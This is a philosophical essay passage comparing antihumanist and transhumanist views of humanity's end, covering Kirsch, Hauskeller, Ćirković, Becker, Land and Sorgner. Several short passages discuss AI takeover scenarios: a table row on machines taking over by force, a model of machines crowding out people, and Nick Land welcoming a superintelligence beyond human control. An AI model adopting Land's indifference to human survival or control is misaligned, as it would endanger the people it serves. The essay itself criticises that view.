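Kirsch calls the environmentalists' position *Anthropocene antihumanism*. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period when people have reshaped the whole Earth. Antihumanism, as used here, is the view that the end of humanity would be no loss, or even a gain. Most environmentalists don't believe this. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, only wanted methods of insect control that would not destroy us along with the insects. But the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, according to The New York Review of Books, wants everyone to stop reproducing at once, and is saddened that no plague or war has wiped us out. Kirsch also counts Benatar as an antihumanist, although Benatar is concerned with suffering rather than damage to nature.

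In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, an Atlantic essay adapted from the book, Kirsch says the two camps differ mainly about meaning. Antihumanists think the universe can have meaning without any minds in it, while transhumanists think it needs minds, but not necessarily human ones. Both camps envision a future from which we have disappeared, "and rightfully so". He suspects that both attract people who want a great moral purpose and are willing to sacrifice their own species for it.

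The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's image of humanity standing on a crumbling mountain ledge. Ord puts the chance that we will destroy ourselves in the next hundred years at about one in six. Antihumanists expect us to fall, while transhumanists expect us to climb to safety and become something else on the way up.

For the people on the ledge, this difference is enormous. A species can end in several ways, and Kirsch's thesis covers them all.

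| How *Homo sapiens* ends | Does it kill anyone? | Do minds like ours or better remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops having children | No | No |
| Everyone chooses enhancement | No | Yes |
| Machines take over by force | Yes | Perhaps |
| A plague kills everyone | Yes | No |

Benatar wants the first of these, and most transhumanists would accept only the second. The Atlantic essay is right that neither would try to save the species no matter what, but we can infer little from this about how they value the people in it. *A World Beyond Us*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, similarly complains that Kirsch largely ignores the difference between total extinction and the end of industrial civilisation. The New York Review's critic thinks Kirsch applies his label too broadly, since it also covers philosophers who merely deny that people are superior to other objects, and adds that transhumanists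 want to accelerate humanity's development, not abolish humanity.

Kirsch has answered that even false prophecies can change history, and that the two camps may become political allies. In the John Templeton Foundation interview *Welcoming the End of Our World*, he imagines both camps deciding that 70 million people would be better than 7 billion. This seems unlikely, because Elon Musk, who wants people to merge with AI, regularly complains that birth rates are too low, and Ord hopes that our descendants will fill other worlds with life.

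In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be*, Bakewell defends humanism. She calls transhumanists and those who welcome extinction opposites that "meet at the extremes", because both treat present humanity as something to leave behind. She once loved the end of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), in which the last children dissolve into a cosmic mind. Now it makes her grieve for everything that is lost with them, down to a Renaissance recipe for grilled eel. That loss is a good reason not to merge into one mind, but it is no reason to refuse a longer life, in which people could still enjoy such things.

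### Is life not good enough?

In *The delusion behind upgrading humanity or ending it*, the philosopher Hauskeller compares transhumanists with antinatalists. He argues that both think life as it is now is not good enough to be truly worth living, and that they disagree only about what to do about it. He thinks this judgment is wrong, because suffering and setbacks belong to a good life and we should want a healthy amount of them.

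In *Ephemeroi*, Hauskeller (2019) writes that transhumanists take it as a personal insult that nearly anything can kill us, from a virus to a falling brick. He believes that this vulnerability also connects us to the world and to one another, and that life would not be much of an adventure if nobody could be hurt and nothing could be lost. He also argues that people who know how to use the present don't need endless time, while others wouldn't know what to do with it. Benatar holds that we are trapped because life and death are both bad. Hauskeller replies that the trap exists only for someone who accepts both claims.

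Most transhumanists accept only the pessimists' complaint about death. Bostrom once imagined his 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever and finding each day a joy. Someone who wants another ninety years at eighty usually likes being alive. Hauskeller grants that the transhumanist's fear of ageing shows "a keen appreciation of the value of living", which is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis he attributes to transhumanists.

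His charge does fit a few people. Pearce says that "bringing pain-ridden life into the world without prior consent is morally indefensible", so he judges present lives much as Benatar does. The charge would also fit the pessimist whom Moen hopes to convert. Such people see enhancement as a rescue, while Bostrom sees it as an improvement to something already good.

In defending setbacks, Hauskeller also leaves open how many we need. Suppose medicine stopped ageing but could not prevent accidents and infections. If a person's risk of dying stayed at about one in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a healthy young adult, the average life would last about 1,000 years. People would be less vulnerable than we are, but they could still lose a friend, fail at their work or die in a climbing accident.

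One of Hauskeller's own examples counts against the idea that pain brings people together. In 1929 George Orwell spent several weeks in a public hospital in France, where two nurses strapped a burning mustard poultice to his chest while other patients gathered to enjoy the sight. Hauskeller tells the story to show how suffering isolates people. If it does, then kindness brings us together rather than pain itself, and people can be kind to someone who is lonely or disappointed without anybody being in agony.

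His answer to antinatalism is stronger because it doesn't depend on setbacks. In *Anti-natalism, Pollyannaism, and Asymmetry* (2022) he agrees with Benatar that it is wrong to create unhappy people and not wrong to leave happy ones uncreated. He argues that this is because we have duties only to people who exist or will exist. An unhappy child will exist if we create it, but a happy child whom nobody conceives never will. It follows that having children is permissible but not required, and that we would not have been better off if we had never been born.

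### Must new forms of life replace old ones?

The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, answers Kirsch on behalf of transhumanists. He accuses Kirsch of assuming that evolutionary progress wipes out whatever came before. When microbes that use oxygen appeared, those that live without it survived. Complex cells left bacteria alive and gave them new places to live. Some species still reproduce without sex. Mammals spread across the world after the dinosaurs, yet lizards and birds remain. Ćirković thinks people like us could similarly live alongside posthumans.

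These examples prove that replacement is not inevitable. To show that it is unlikely, Ćirković would also have to count the cases in which it did occur. His examples concern huge groups of species, whereas humanity is a single species. Lizards as a group have survived the rise of mammals, but cats and rats have exterminated particular lizard species on many islands. More than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, though often for reasons unrelated to a superior rival.

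The closest parallel, how other species have fared alongside humans, is less comforting. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans reaching Europe, though many living people carry a little of their DNA. Researchers still argue about how far we were to blame. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival. Chimpanzees and gorillas have survived so far, but they are endangered and have no say in what happens to their forests. A person could accept everything Ćirković says about coexistence and still dread a future like theirs.

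Whether two kinds of creature can coexist depends largely on how far they need the same things. Suppose the Earth could support K people if there were no machines. If there are M machines, and each takes up as much land, energy and material as α people need, the room left for people in the simplest ecological model of competition is

people = K − αM

Suppose the Earth has room for 10 billion people when there are no machines (K), and there are 50 billion machines (M). If each machine takes up a tenth of what a person needs, there is room for 5 billion people, and if each takes up a fifth, there is room for none. Bacteria do well among animals because animals take little from them and give them guts to live in. Machines that worked in space and collected sunlight there might also take almost nothing from us, but machines that covered the Earth with power stations would take a great deal.

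Unlike bacteria, intelligent machines could also decide to leave us room, or people could design them to. We cannot infer from biology whether they would, because that depends on a superintelligence's goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares think its makers cannot control. Ćirković dismisses the idea that AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense", but his evidence is far too weak to justify that.

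His examples fit enhanced human beings better. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America without most modern technology, and their numbers are growing even though their neighbours have cars and computers. Unenhanced people might live among posthumans in much the same way. But the Amish depend on neighbours who respect their property and obey the same laws.

Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who regards future AIs as our descendants and says that natural selection favours parents who side with their descendants, however strange. Hanson's argument is a reason not to mind if humans die out, which is the attitude Kirsch finds among transhumanists, but it doesn't show that we would survive. Ćirković similarly argues that a world without human bodies could still have our values. He adds that most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary people neither necessary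 nor desirable. That is probably true, but he cites no survey.

### Which choices stay open?

Ćirković has a better argument, which is that extinction ends all further choice. A society that tried enhancement and regretted it might be able to stop, and could even decide to die out later. Anyone unsure whether human life is worth continuing therefore has a reason to wait.

Benatar would not be persuaded, because he isn't unsure and every year of waiting creates more people who suffer. Some forms of enhancement also close off choices. If people hand control to a superintelligence that ignores them, they may live for centuries without being able to take it back. Ćirković's argument therefore gives much stronger support to changes people can try and reverse than to building such a machine.

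He is confident that antihumanism will never win everywhere, because any society that adopted it would collapse and serve as a warning to the rest. But he worries that the world's cultures are growing more alike, which could eventually leave nobody to heed the warning. He thinks settling space would help keep them different.

Ćirković also attacks Kirsch's middle way, a humanism that wants neither extinction nor replacement. He calls it unstable and asks whether humanists would ban advanced AI research or space settlement. He also asks how a liberal society that left human nature alone would deal with a fanatic who got hold of a weapon of mass destruction. In the end, he says, the only real alternatives are antihumanism and transhumanism.

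Ćirković reaches this conclusion partly by definition, because he counts as transhumanist any thought or action which assumes that people can rationally improve the human condition through knowledge. That includes vaccination, so by his definition most humanists are already transhumanists. On a narrower definition, a middle way can be quite stable. For example, most countries have allowed kidney transplants for decades while forbidding people to sell their kidneys. The fanatic is a problem for everyone, and enhancement could make him more dangerous, given Verdoux's principle that powerful technologies also have bad uses.

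Kirsch is not confident that the middle way will last. He told the Templeton interviewer that people do not give up a technology just because they dislike where it is heading. The American Scholar essay criticises the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks our disgust at cloning contains a wisdom we cannot put into words. People once felt the same disgust at homosexuality, so disgust is a poor guide. The essay predicts that gene editing will become as ordinary as in vitro fertilisation, which once seemed sinister and has since produced some eight million people. Yet the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 went to prison for it, which shows that societies can enforce limits on a technology when they want to, at least for a while.

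### Becker against the billionaires

Ćirković pairs Kirsch with another American writer, the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker, but treats Becker far more harshly. Becker published *More Everything Forever* in 2025. According to *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, an interview with him, he sees mind uploading, the singularity, space colonies and human-level AI as parts of one project, in which technology is supposed to solve all our problems. *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that he thinks the billionaires behind this project have plenty of money but little relevant expertise.

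According to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, Becker finds no good evidence that these futures will come about, or that they should. He thinks the fear of rogue AI distracts people from climate change, and that talk of immortality disguises a hunger for power. Publishers Weekly's *More Everything Forever* reports his case that repairing the Earth will always be a better option than settling Mars, which is extremely cold, has low gravity and lacks the oxygen and water that people need.

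None of this implies that human life is bad. Becker wants to look after the world we have, which puts him close to Kirsch's humanists. Ćirković nevertheless accuses him of being "anti-anti-extinction", meaning that he attacks people trying to prevent our extinction. Ćirković quotes a passage in which Becker says that even if an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs struck Earth, he would rather be here than in the kind of Martian base Musk wants. Everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars would certainly die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that a settlement would need supplies only at first. They could both be right, because Becker is describing a base and Ćirković is describing a self-sufficient colony, which nobody yet knows how to build.

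Ćirković also says Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. But people can do harm while attempting the impossible. A company that fails to build a superintelligence may still gain enormous power, and Becker can consistently want to limit that.

The two men also disagree about what technology can do. Becker argues that our greatest problems are mostly social: "Technology can't heal the world. We have to do that ourselves." Ćirković borrows a much wider definition from the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology the active human interface with the material world, and concludes that social solutions are technology too. That definition makes Becker's statement false but leaves his point unanswered, because a better computer still won't persuade a government to share its wealth. Ćirković also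 calls Becker's book bankrupt when Becker admits that he doesn't know what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space, but a person can recognize that a dream is flawed without knowing what should replace it.

Becker's habit of treating the project as a whole causes a different problem, because evidence for one part may not support the others. After his book appeared, Anthropic reported a rapid rise in the share of its research that Claude leads. That rise makes superintelligence harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make warming Mars any more feasible.

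### Land's singularity without us

Ćirković says an alliance between antihumanists and transhumanists is impossible. But the British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, combines a singularitarian's forecast with an antihumanist's indifference to our fate. In "Meltdown" (1994) he described capitalism and computing as a single self-reinforcing process that grows ever faster. In his account, people help it along for now, but "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", an outcome he welcomed.

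Land accepts something like Good's loop and agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that its product will not share our values. They want to stop the loop for that reason, while he despises attempts to keep it under human control. He also has little in common with the other antihumanists. MacCormack wants to save nature and Ligotti wants suffering to end, but Land cares about the growth of intelligence, regardless of what happens to nature or how anyone feels.

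In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land argued for expecting his side to win. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. Land replied that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete a mind that puts effort into anything else. But the paperclip machine has the same reason to improve itself, because a cleverer machine will eventually make more paperclips. It could put off making any until it had no rivals left.

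Even if Land is right about who would win, that would not make the winner worth supporting. A gardener can prefer flowers to an invasive weed that outcompetes them. Hanson's appeal to natural selection has the same weakness.

### A transhumanist without utopia

The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner shares the pessimists' low opinion of life, but he wants to make life better. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2021) he calls himself a "positive pessimist". He agrees with Schopenhauer that life is mostly striving and frustration. We sit in traffic jams, waiting rooms and meetings, and our moments of fulfilment are rare and short. But technology has reduced poverty and child mortality, so he thinks we should keep using it. He rejects utopias, because fanatics may sacrifice living people for a perfect society that can never exist.

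Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, agrees with Sorgner that transhumanists should seek longer healthy lives rather than immortality. But he thinks transhumanists need to be optimists in his sense, expecting the good to prevail over the bad with technology's help. He also doubts Schopenhauer's starting point, because surveys find that most people are satisfied with their lives and he considers them the best judges. Benatar's evidence about selective memory weakens the claim that people are the best judges of their own lives.

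Sorgner's argument doesn't require the good in life to outweigh the bad. Suppose 70 of every 100 waking hours are unpleasant and technology reduces this to 55. Life would still be mostly unpleasant, but anyone would want the change, and doctors have the same reason to treat chronic pain.

Danaher's objection to Sorgner's nihilism is more serious. Sorgner says that everything is always changing, so there are no stable facts for our judgements to match, and that moral claims are neither true nor false. Danaher replies that "everything is always changing" would itself have to be a fact. A fact can also change and still be a fact, such as whether he is wearing a blue jumper. And if "a longer healthy life is good" is no truer than its opposite, he cannot see why anyone should become a transhumanist. Sorgner could answer that people need only share his preferences, and nearly everybody prefers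 less pain. That would be enough to win people over to transhumanism, but it would give him no argument against Benatar, who prefers that no more people be born.

Danaher and Sorgner disagree less about utopia than they seem to. Danaher distinguishes a *blueprint* utopia, such as Plato's rigidly ordered republic, from a *horizonal* one, which has no final form and keeps experimenting. He dislikes blueprint utopias as much as Sorgner does, and says that Sorgner's tolerant, changing society is already a horizonal utopia.

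That kind of utopia does seem to confirm one of Hauskeller's complaints, that nothing is ever good enough for transhumanists, since the people in it would always be looking for something better. But a novelist who is dissatisfied with every book she finishes, and starts another, does not wish she had never written any.
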